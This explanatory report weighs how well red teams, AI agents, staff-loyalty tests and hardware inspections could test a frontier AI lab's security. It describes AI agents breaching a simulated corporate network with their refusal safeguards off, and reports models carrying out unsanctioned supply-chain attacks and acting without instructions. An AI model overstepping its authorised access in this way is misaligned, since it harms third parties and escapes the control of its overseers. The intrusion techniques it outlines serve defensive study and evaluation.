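Military teams run some kinds of tests that the labs have not publicly described. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E sponsored nine missions in which teams tested the physical security of military facilities. At several of them, the teams found weaknesses that would have let an intruder go on to attack the networks. DOT&E also ran six long campaigns in which red teams kept their access to military networks and used a foothold in one part of the world to prepare attacks in another, as a real adversary would.

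Even so, the military does not let its testers do everything an enemy would. Commanders remained wary of simulated attacks that might disrupt a training exercise, though they allowed controlled ones with little impact. DOT&E also had to work with the owners of sensitive networks to get red teams approved in time, and it lists off-limits networks among the flaws it found in tests of weapons and other systems. The Pentagon faces these limits even though it owns most of what it tests. A lab in the middle of an expensive training run would have similar reasons to refuse realistic attacks.

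CISA's red team has fewer restrictions when it tests other federal agencies. By law, CISA may look for weaknesses in federal systems without notifying the agency or asking its permission. In 2023 the team spent about eight months on an exercise called SILENTSHIELD against a large, unnamed civilian agency, playing a state attacker for the first five months and then helping the defenders.

The team first got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had not patched. It found an encrypted password in an old backup, guessed the password from a common word list, and eventually took over that whole part of the network. But it could not get from there into the agency's Windows computers, so it sent phishing emails to employees who often dealt with the public, and one employee opened the attachment or link that let the team in. It then found a file of administrators' passwords that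 a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the passwords had not changed in more than eight years. The team used these to work its way up to control of the agency's entire Windows network, and then reached computers at a partner organisation.

The agency's security centre never detected the team. When one of the team's programs malfunctioned and sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon, the monitoring tools did not flag it as unusual. Security software had quarantined some of the team's programs, including the original phishing program, but staff did not always look at the alerts. Some system administrators noticed something odd and investigated for weeks without the security centre knowing, while the team watched them and moved its tools. After meeting its first goals, the team used cruder methods to attract attention. After five months, it told the security centre about the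 intrusion.

CISA says the exercise simulated a sophisticated state, and the team did show the patience and care of one. CISA's account describes no zero-days, bribed employees or break-ins, because the team never needed them. The exercise is therefore weak evidence of how the team would do against a well-defended lab. A tester also cannot be quite as patient as a spy, because real attackers may be using the flaws it finds. The team told a few trusted contacts about the unpatched server as soon as it got in, but the agency still took more than two weeks to fix it, and CISA found that somebody else had exploited the same flaw.

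CISA could not test an AI lab without notice on its own authority, because its power to run no-notice tests covers only federal systems. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes a test of a private-sector organisation in a critical infrastructure sector, which CISA ran at the organisation's request.

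## Do AI agents let private testers match a state?

States have an advantage in hacking partly because few people can break into well-defended systems, and an intelligence service can assign a hundred specialists to one target for a year. AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, can now do some of this work for a few hundred dollars. A private red team using them might need far fewer experts.

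### The UK's Zero Energy test

The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed.

The network, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and protective software on its computers. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in earlier tests, but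 did not do so here. It told the models to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows computers and left them to work out how.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI said that both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which no model had done in the institute's earlier tests. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

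AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse much hacking work. That difference matters little for judging what approved testers could do, because a lab can give them a version that refuses less.

A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details, so in effect they started as attackers who already had a foothold. RAND's benchmarks give human testers inside access too, so the result is useful evidence of how well an agent could test a lab's inner defences, but much weaker evidence of how well it could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

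A bigger problem is that nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, although protective software ran on the computers. State hackers have to stay hidden, often for years, and CISA's team did so for five months in SILENTSHIELD. Even if an agent solved Zero Energy every time, that wouldn't show it could avoid detection inside a lab.

The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through.

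Even so, AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A bigger budget or a skilled person guiding the agent might have improved it, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That measurement matters most here because a private firm would normally use both people and agents, but nobody has published it.

### Progress since the spring

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. In AISI's tests, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A newer version later finished in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The newer version also became the first model to solve an industrial control network, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder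 than The Last Ones but cannot say by how much.

AISI also tracks progress by how long a human expert would need to do the hacking tasks that a model can complete. In February it estimated that the length of tasks that models completed 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier it had estimated eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

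### Did Mythos break into the NSA's systems?

On 11 June US Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, reported that the head of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, had said Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks ...".

Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* places Warner's remark in an Intelligence Committee hearing. He may instead have made it at the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), an open hearing on the same day, since he sits on that committee too. Virtual Uncle's newsletter article *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America* quotes him at greater length, saying "thank God it was Anthropic" and warning against relying on voluntary testing by a less ethical chief executive. Warner was using the NSA story as evidence for compulsory tests of frontier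 models.

Other accounts report something well short of a break-in. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* describes a controlled exercise by Anthropic and the agency. It cites an unnamed US official who told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities within hours.

Shashank Joshi, who reported the remark in The Economist, later wrote that it would be a mistake to read it literally. He said the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions", as quoted in Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) reviewed the public record later in June and found no incident report and no independent confirmation of which systems Mythos had attacked, or how.

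Even if the remark is literally true, a private firm might not be able to do the same, because the NSA knew its own networks, could choose where the test started, and had the authority to attack them. Warner's account is weak evidence that a model can find a way through a defended network in hours, which AISI has measured directly.

### What agents add to a private red team

Agents help private testers most with finding flaws. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra found exploitable zero-days in browsers and operating systems on its own. A testing firm with such a model might not need to buy exploits from brokers. It would also lose less when a client reported a flaw to the software's maker, because it could look for another. That would remove part of the advantage a state gets from its stock of zero-days.

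The model still failed the hardest tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested whether it could achieve security objectives on real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the tasks graded Easy, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, but none of the Elite ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% in each of the first three grades and also failed every Elite task. If leading intelligence services employ people who can do Elite tasks, as seems likely, GPT-6 Astra could not have replaced them, though its successor may do better.

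The largest change is in cost. At $168 a run, the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation would pay for nearly 60,000 attempts on a network like Zero Energy. A real lab's network is bigger, so each attempt would probably cost more. Runs of the same model also tend to miss the same routes, so after the first few hundred runs a firm would probably learn more by trying a different model or hiring a few good people.

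Cheap runs are more useful for retesting a lab as its software changes. Running an agent every day at $168 would cost about $61,000 a year, which is very little for a frontier lab.

### What agents cannot add

An AI agent can't befriend an engineer over several years, enter a building or alter a server on its way to a data centre, so agents don't reduce the state's advantages in human spying and physical access. Those advantages may matter more if a lab uses agents to fix its software flaws, because spies then have more reason to target its staff.

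An agent also gives a firm no new legal authority, and it may worsen the firm's legal position. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A lab cannot authorise an attack on a supplier on the supplier's behalf. The problem has also occurred outside simulations. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) said in August that OpenAI's models acted "without any instructions to take those actions" in the Hugging Face incident.

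A human tester who finds a route into a supplier's network can stop and phone the client. A firm using agents would need technical barriers to make them stop, and would have to trust those barriers to contain a model that is very good at getting past barriers. The barriers would also prevent the agents from testing routes that a state could still try.

### Attackers get agents too

Private testers with agents are much stronger than they were a year ago, but so are states. RAND's lowest grade of attacker, an amateur with up to $1,000, could pay for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost. RAND's 2024 scale therefore understates what attackers can now do with each budget.

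Safeguards should stop most amateurs from using the public model this way. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A state could instead steal a model's weights and train the refusals out, or use a model whose weights anyone can download. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that downloadable models were closer behind the best closed ones in hacking than in 2025, when it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. It warned that this did not show whether downloadable models would match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

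The same progress makes a clean test result go out of date sooner. Suppose a firm had used GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, to test a network like Zero Energy. Going by AISI's results, Sol would have failed every time, and the firm could honestly have reported that it found no way in. By mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra was getting in every time, so the firm's finding would no longer hold even if the network hadn't changed.

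Britain's NCSC wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that this progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". For a lab, this means that the date of a test and the model the testers used now matter as much as which firm ran it.

### The labs control the best tools

The strongest hacking models belong to the companies that most need testing. Anthropic limited Mythos to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that had about 150 members by mid-June. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests only to approved security users in its Daybreak programme, and monitors how they use it.

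This gives a lab a new kind of influence over its testers. If an ordinary client declines to hire a firm again, the firm loses one contract. A lab could also withdraw access to its model, which could damage the firm's work for every other client. No lab is known to have threatened this, but a firm about to report something embarrassing would presumably consider that risk.

Monitoring by the model's developer creates a second difficulty. If a firm used OpenAI's model to attack OpenAI, the company could in principle watch the attack, giving its defenders a warning that a foreign spy would not. If the firm used OpenAI's model to attack Anthropic, OpenAI might learn where its rival was weak. The firm could avoid both problems by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but that model would be weaker than the best closed models and so a less convincing stand-in for a state.

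A lab could instead give a private firm a version of its model without safeguards, like the one AISI had for its Zero Energy tests, and promise not to monitor its use. The firm would then hold one of the most capable hacking tools in existence, which would make it a target for the states it was imitating.

Governments can also cut off access to the tools. On 12 June, the day after Warner's remark, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not practically check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. AISI lost its access to Mythos. The NSA and some of the earliest Glasswing partners kept access to the older Mythos Preview.

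## Can anyone test whether lab staff would spy?

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two days, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. They allege that cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

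Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and is due to go on trial on 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI says it has found no proof that he stole code or customers' data. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character".

Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage. They allege that he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). On 24 November Judge Alex Tse, who had earlier ordered him held as a flight risk, allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence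 said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret verdicts stood, and Ding is appealing.

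Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and later founded his own company. According to his indictment, he got around Google's monitoring by copying text from company files into the notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but it still went unnoticed for well over a year. Google found these uploads only after it learned in December 2023 that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of another company.

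Neither case has established that a government recruited anyone at an AI lab. A clearer example comes from Twitter, where Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships in the Middle East. He took bribes to pass users' private information to Saudi officials, according to SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia*. In 2022 a jury convicted him on six charges, including acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him of five others.

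A lab could test how its staff would respond to a foreign intelligence service by staging an approach itself. These tests could range from an everyday nuisance to something close to torture.

| Test | Who may run it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated phishing | The lab or a firm it hires | Privacy law and fairness to staff |
| Fake recruiters | The lab or a firm it hires | Law on secret recording, privacy and discrimination |
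| Staged bribes | The lab or a firm it hires, with legal advice | Employment law, and the risk of creating a crime |
| Stings | Law enforcement, usually against a suspect | Entrapment |
| Simulated blackmail | Nobody, unless the target knows it is an exercise | Extortion law and harm to the target |

### Phishing and fake recruiters

Many companies send their own staff fake phishing emails and count who clicks. Staff usually agree to this in general terms when they accept the company's security policy, but the company doesn't warn them about particular emails. Even this mild deception can go wrong. In December 2020, the web company GoDaddy sent employees a fake offer of a $650 holiday bonus, told about 500 who fell for it that they had failed a security test, and then had to apologise.

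Phishing tests measure how careless employees are, which matters a great deal for defending against hackers, but they provide almost no evidence about loyalty. An employee who would never sell a secret might click on a phishing link that a colleague already selling secrets is careful enough to spot.

A fake recruiter comes closer to what spies do. In 2021 Britain's domestic intelligence service, MI5, said that fake online profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British people over five years. A tester could pose as a consultancy and offer a lab's engineers a few hundred dollars for a phone call about the AI industry. The questions would start with public information and move gradually toward the lab's secrets. The lab would learn at what point people stopped answering and how many told the security team.

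A private firm could run this test with the lab's permission, but several rules would restrict it. LinkedIn bans false profiles. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to recording, so the tester would have to take notes. Britain's data protection regulator considers covert monitoring of workers justified only in exceptional circumstances, so random testing would be hard to defend at a London lab such as Google DeepMind. American labour law protects employees who discuss pay and conditions with one another. A fake recruiter who drew out complaints about these and passed them to managers would be giving the lab information it shouldn't collect.

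The test also has to separate disloyalty from ordinary ambition. An engineer can legally consider a job in Riyadh or Beijing, and a lab could not fairly fail an engineer for being interested in one. It could fail an engineer for disclosing confidential information, if its rules had made clear what was confidential.

The lab also shouldn't choose whom to test by nationality. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by national origin, and immigration law separately restricts discrimination by citizenship in hiring and firing. According to *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026), Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee, so a programme aimed at Saudi staff would have singled out one person. It would also have missed an insider like Abouammo, who is an American citizen. A lab could more easily defend a programme that chose people by what they could access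 and included managers and security staff.

The most useful result of such a test is probably the share of people who report the approach. Suppose a foreign service approaches employees one after another until it either recruits somebody or somebody reports it. If *a* is the chance that a target accepts and *r* is the chance that a target who refuses will tell the lab, the chance that the service gets a recruit first is

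*a* / [*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*].

If 1% of the staff approached accept and one in ten refusers report the approach, the service recruits someone before anyone reports it about 9% of the time. If half of the refusers report, that falls to 2%. These rates are invented, and a competent service would not choose its targets at random. If it could find people with a 30% chance of accepting, it would recruit someone first 81% of the time when one in ten refusers report, and 46% of the time when half do. Reporting helps even against a careful recruiter, and a lab can encourage it by training staff and thanking those who come forward.

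### Staged bribes

RAND's benchmark for SL4, the level meant to stop most ordinary state operations, includes occasional integrity tests of employees. RAND relied heavily on interviews for its benchmarks, but only two of the 32 experts it interviewed specialized in insider threats. These tests should be examined more closely before anyone treats them as standard practice.

Police forces have the most experience with such tests. New York's police department expanded its programme in the 1990s after a corruption scandal, and the Australian state of New South Wales wrote integrity testing into its police law. In a typical test, an undercover colleague hands an officer a supposedly lost wallet full of cash and checks whether all the money reaches the station. Some tests are random, while others target officers already under suspicion.

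One argument for doing the same in a lab is deterrence. An officer who suspects that a bribe is a test has good reason to report it, even if he would otherwise have been tempted. Lab staff who knew about a testing programme might report real approaches for the same reason.

However, a lost wallet presents the whole temptation at once, and the officer decides within minutes. Recruiting a spy can take months of friendship and small favours before anyone mentions secrets. The recruiter may also work through other people. In 2025 the US Department of Justice accused two people of helping Chinese intelligence to recruit members of the American military and to deliver cash by "dead drop", a hidden payment left for someone to collect. A test in which a stranger offers an engineer $50,000 in a car park imitates this poorly. An engineer with millions of dollars in shares might easily refuse that offer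 and still accept one from a friend, for a cause, or when short of money after a divorce.

Testing staff this way also creates legal problems. An employee who agrees to sell secrets to a tester may have committed a crime even if the files are fake, because an American appeals court ruled in 1998 that attempted theft of trade secrets does not require real ones. The lab would then have to decide whether to tell the FBI about a crime that its own tester had suggested. In the United States the entrapment defence normally covers only pressure from the government, so an employee caught by a private tester might have less legal protection than one caught by an FBI agent. If the FBI had asked for the test, though, a court might treat the tester as working for the government.

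A lab could avoid some of these problems by deciding in advance not to prosecute or dismiss anyone who fails the test. But it could hardly leave someone in charge of its model weights after they had agreed to sell them. It would at least have to move that person to other work, and colleagues would notice.

A firm that ran the test would also find it hard to publish the results. If only 20 people can access the weights, reporting that one of them took a bribe would put all 20 under suspicion. The lab would have reasons to keep such a finding quiet too.

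### Stings

The FBI can go further than a private tester, as it did with Stewart Nozette, an American scientist who had worked on space and defence programmes and once held high-level security clearances. In September 2009 an undercover FBI agent phoned him, claiming to work for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Nozette met the agent that day and said he was willing to work for Israel. Over the next few weeks he supplied classified information for cash. He pleaded guilty to attempted espionage in 2011 and received a 13-year sentence. The US government did not accuse Israel of any wrongdoing.

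The FBI had specific reasons to test Nozette. Investigators were already looking into whether he had defrauded the government, and he had told a colleague that if the authorities tried to jail him, he would go abroad and tell another country everything he knew. He had also spent years as a paid consultant to a company owned by the Israeli government, which made the agent's story believable. He might have turned down an agent posing as a Russian. Because the FBI tested only one suspect, the result can't be used to estimate how many other scientists would have done the same.

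Entrapment law makes it difficult to use stings more widely. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a Nebraska man's conviction because government agencies had spent 26 months tempting him by post to order illegal material, and prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him. A sting that imitated a foreign recruiter's long friendship and repeated offers would therefore give the employee a stronger defence than a quick offer. Canadian law is stricter and generally does not let police offer someone the chance to commit a crime unless they have a reasonable suspicion or are conducting a genuine investigation.

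These rules govern whether a conviction stands, so a government could in theory run realistic stings on lab staff and never prosecute. But it would then be secretly tempting many people whom nobody suspected, and no court would review its conduct. The lab could not consent on its staff's behalf, and staff who found out might trust their own government's agents less when they needed to report a foreign agent.

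### Blackmail and threats

A state can recruit a lab employee with money, but it can also threaten to reveal an affair, or to arrest the employee's parents if they live within its reach. A lab would want to know how its staff would react, but neither a private firm nor a government can ethically find out.

The test works only if the target believes the threat. Someone who believes that her father is about to go to prison suffers real fear, which no later explanation can undo, and she might run away, pay someone, or hurt herself before she learns the truth. If she knows that the threat is false, she is safe, but testers learn little from her reaction about what she would do if it were true.

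Getting staff to consent in advance does not make it acceptable to test them with realistic threats. Staff can reasonably agree to receive a fake phishing email without knowing when it will come. But they may agree to receive a convincing threat on the same terms only to keep their jobs, and the relatives named in the threat have not agreed at all. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids researchers to deceive people about studies that are reasonably expected to cause severe emotional distress. Security tests are not psychological research, but the reason for the rule applies equally to them.

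Testing staff with fake threats may also be illegal. California's extortion statute covers threats to expose a secret or report someone's immigration status when the aim is to get property from the victim. The lab's permission would be a poor defence for a tester, since the threat is made to the employee. An intelligence agency may have more legal cover to deceive staff, but its threats would frighten them just as much.

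Military survival training is the closest thing to an exception. American forces put some personnel through simulated capture and interrogation, which can be very harsh. But the trainees know they are on a course that will end. The course prepares them for captivity, and instructors can't learn from watching someone hold out for a few days whether that person would betray a secret to save a child.

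A lab can test how it would respond to an employee being coerced without frightening anybody. A volunteer could tell the security team that a foreign official had threatened a relative, with only one or two senior people knowing the story was false. The lab would learn whether the team called the right government contact and removed the volunteer's access without treating him as a criminal. This matters because a real victim might not ask for help for fear of losing a job or a visa.

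### Lie detectors

If staging approaches is so difficult, a lab might prefer to question its staff with a polygraph. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private American employers from requiring or requesting such a test. It makes an exception for investigations into losses such as theft or industrial espionage, if the employer reasonably suspects a particular employee who had access. A lab that found a hidden listening device could therefore ask a suspect to take a polygraph, but could not routinely screen everyone who handles model weights. The act does not apply to government employees, and the government may also test some of its contractors' staff.

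Polygraph screening would not work well even if it were legal. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined 10 spies among 10,000 employees and made a fairly generous assumption about the test's accuracy. If the examiners set the threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If they set it high enough to fail only 40 people, 38 of those would be innocent and 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

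At the lower threshold, about 32 of 200 innocent lab staff would fail. The lab would have to investigate all of them or start ignoring failures, and if it ignored failures, the test would protect nothing. The council accepted that polygraphs might deter some people and prompt others to confess, but concluded that the tests were not accurate enough to rely on for screening. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two polygraphs while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

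A polygraph examiner also usually asks about the past. An honest employee can pass on Monday and receive a first approach on Tuesday.

### Assuming that somebody has already agreed

A lab could ask how much damage a disloyal employee could do instead of trying to measure loyalty. Suppose 200 people have enough access to steal the weights, and each has an independent 1% chance (an invented figure) of agreeing to spy if a foreign state approaches them. The chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 87%.

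Testing those people would not settle whether any of them would spy. If the lab staged perfectly realistic bribes for 50 of them, there would be a 61% chance that all 50 would refuse. Even if they did, there would still be a 78% chance that at least one of the other 150 would accept a real offer.

Giving fewer people access helps much more. With 20 people instead of 200, the chance that at least one accepts falls to 18%. If nobody can copy the weights without a second person's help, a state needs two recruits. The chance that it could find two is about 60% among 200 people, but under 2% among 20. This arithmetic supports the researchers who called for tighter controls on what employees can reach after the OpenAI arrest, as reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026).

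Assuming independence understates the lab's risk in some ways. A state that knows only 20 people matter can study each of them closely. If this raised the acceptance rate to 5%, the chance of at least one recruit would be 64%. The first recruit could also suggest whom to approach next. But no state would approach all 200 people, because somebody would probably report it.

A test based on this reasoning assumes that the state has already recruited an insider. The lab gives a tester the laptop, login and building pass that come with a real job there, or asks a willing employee to play the part. The tester then tries to take a harmless file as large as the model's weights, along with some marked research documents, without the ordinary security staff knowing about the exercise. The lab records what got out, how long it took and when anyone noticed. METR's three-week exercise at Anthropic used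 similar inside access, but to examine what an AI agent could do.

Google could have used such a test to find out whether its monitoring would catch the method Ding used. The tester would have needed only a work laptop, the notes app and a personal account. Testers could also hide a bug in a meeting room and time how long staff took to find it. The bug should be a dummy, since recording people without their agreement could be a crime. OpenAI's staff took about two days to find a device built on a $14 board, according to Leavy. That is encouraging, but nobody can tell how many bugs staff have missed.

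Simulating an insider avoids most of the legal problems, because a lab can authorise someone to misuse its own systems, and any competent private firm could run the test. The outside tester should choose which role to simulate from a full list of everyone who can reach the weights, including system administrators and the people who run the monitoring. If the lab chooses, it may pick a junior employee with little access. The findings would be easier to publish because they would be about systems. No particular employee would be embarrassed if a lab announced how many of 12 simulated insiders got a file out.

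The test works much better for weights than for research ideas, which staff carry in their heads. A tester can show that a researcher had access to an idea, but no monitoring system will detect her describing it to a friend over dinner or to a new employer after she resigns.

A tester also can't reproduce years of trust. A colleague may approve an unusual request without reading it if it comes from someone who has been on the team for five years. An employee recruited by a foreign service could copy a few pages a week for a year, with the service advising on what to avoid, while a tester has perhaps a month. A longer exercise with a volunteer who already works at the lab would help with both problems, but the volunteer would have to deceive friends for a year, and few people would agree to that.

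## Can a test find tampered hardware?

A state that can't recruit anyone inside a lab may be able to alter the lab's servers before they arrive. The lab would then install the compromised equipment behind its own guards and firewalls.

### From chip design to data centre

An AI server contains AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, network cards and power supplies, often from different companies. Many of these parts have firmware, which is built-in software that starts and controls them.

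*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) describes how a chip design passes between companies. The designer often buys blocks of circuitry from other companies, and may pay an outside firm to turn the design into a layout, a file that fixes the position of every transistor. A factory called a foundry makes the chips, another company packages them, an equipment maker builds them into a product, and a distributor delivers it.

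| Stage | What an attacker could alter | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The circuit, or a block from another company | Review of the design before manufacture |
| Handover to the foundry | The layout file | Comparing finished chips with the original layout |
| Foundry | Tiny circuits, or the chemicals in the silicon | Chip imaging |
| Packaging | The chip itself, by swapping it | X-rays and electrical tests |
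| Server assembly | Circuit boards and firmware | Comparison with a trusted board, firmware checks |
| Shipping and storage | The same, but for one chosen customer | Tamper seals, then the same checks |
| Data centre | The same, during installation or repair | Repeating the checks after every visit |

An attacker who alters a chip at the foundry could reach every customer who buys it, but any of them might find the change. Someone who intercepts a delivery can alter only the servers going to one lab. When Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote, nobody had reported a hardware Trojan (a malicious change to a chip) outside research. There is much better evidence of tampering with finished equipment.

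### The NSA's intercepted deliveries

Interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer in order to alter it. The clearest account is *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter. Shipments of servers and routers went to a secret location, where NSA staff installed "beacon implants", repackaged the devices and sent them on to the original address. The article ranks these operations among the most productive run by the NSA's hacking unit.

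The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the document in May 2014. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) says the accompanying photo shows an NSA team bugging a Cisco router. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes a fuller version that Der Spiegel published in January 2015. In one case, the beacon in a device sent to Syria's state telecoms company first contacted the NSA after several months, and the NSA then discovered that the device also gave it access to a mobile phone network. A lab that watched its new servers for suspicious traffic for only a few weeks would have missed such a beacon.

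The article doesn't make clear whether the implants were extra components or altered firmware. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* notes that the document contained no information about specific Cisco products or implant techniques. However, Maass's *Core Secrets* reports that a guide to another NSA programme listed "hardware implant-enabling" among the programme's activities.

Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama, and the company later offered to ship equipment to decoy addresses. This helps only as long as the attacker can't find out who the real customer is.

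Israel, like the United States, has altered equipment before delivery. It hid explosives inside pagers bound for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, and thousands of them exploded in September 2024. Hezbollah had strong reasons to check its equipment but still handed out the pagers to its members.

### The disputed Supermicro story

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had put tiny chips on motherboards (main circuit boards) from Supermicro, a Californian server company, and that the boards had reached companies including Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied the central claims, and Supermicro's share price fell by 40% (Sverdlik, 2018, *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg’s Spy Chip Report*). The US Department of Homeland Security told the Senate that it had no evidence to support the article.

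Supermicro then hired an outside firm, which tested a "representative sample" of its motherboards and found no malicious hardware (Supermicro, 2018). A source quoted in *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) identified the firm as Nardello & Co. The firm also examined software and design files.

Bloomberg never retracted the story. In February 2021 it published a second one, which cited 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials and described an FBI investigation that began around 2012 (Schneier, *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*). Supermicro (2021) replied that the US government had never contacted it about any such investigation. In *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, Hackett (2021) asked why none of the alleged spy chips had turned up in public.

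Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, thought spies could plausibly plant chips on motherboards but didn't believe Bloomberg's report that they had. If they had done it in large numbers, he argued, someone would have published a photo of one of the chips. The lack of a photo is probably the best reason to doubt the story. Schneier added that there were easier and less obvious ways to put a back door in network equipment. A lab that searched its servers only for extra chips could therefore miss the methods a state would be more likely to use.

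### How inspection works

Inspectors look for tampering by comparing equipment with something they trust, in one of four main ways:

- **Looking at the board.** Inspectors photograph or X-ray a circuit board and compare it with a trusted one. They may spot an extra component, but not a subtle change inside a chip.
- **Imaging the chip.** Technicians grind and etch a chip to expose its circuits, photograph them with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the layout. The chip never works again.
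- **Measuring it electrically.** An altered circuit may use a little more power, run slightly slower or give off different radio signals.
- **Checking the firmware.** A program calculates a digital fingerprint of the firmware and compares it with the fingerprint of the manufacturer's version.

The trusted reference is often the hardest thing to get. Becker (2013) asked "How to get it?" on a slide about comparing a suspect chip with a reference chip. A lab could buy one server anonymously through another supplier, compare its own deliveries with it, and perhaps discover that someone had altered its order in transit. But if the foundry had altered every chip of that type, the reference would have the same flaw.

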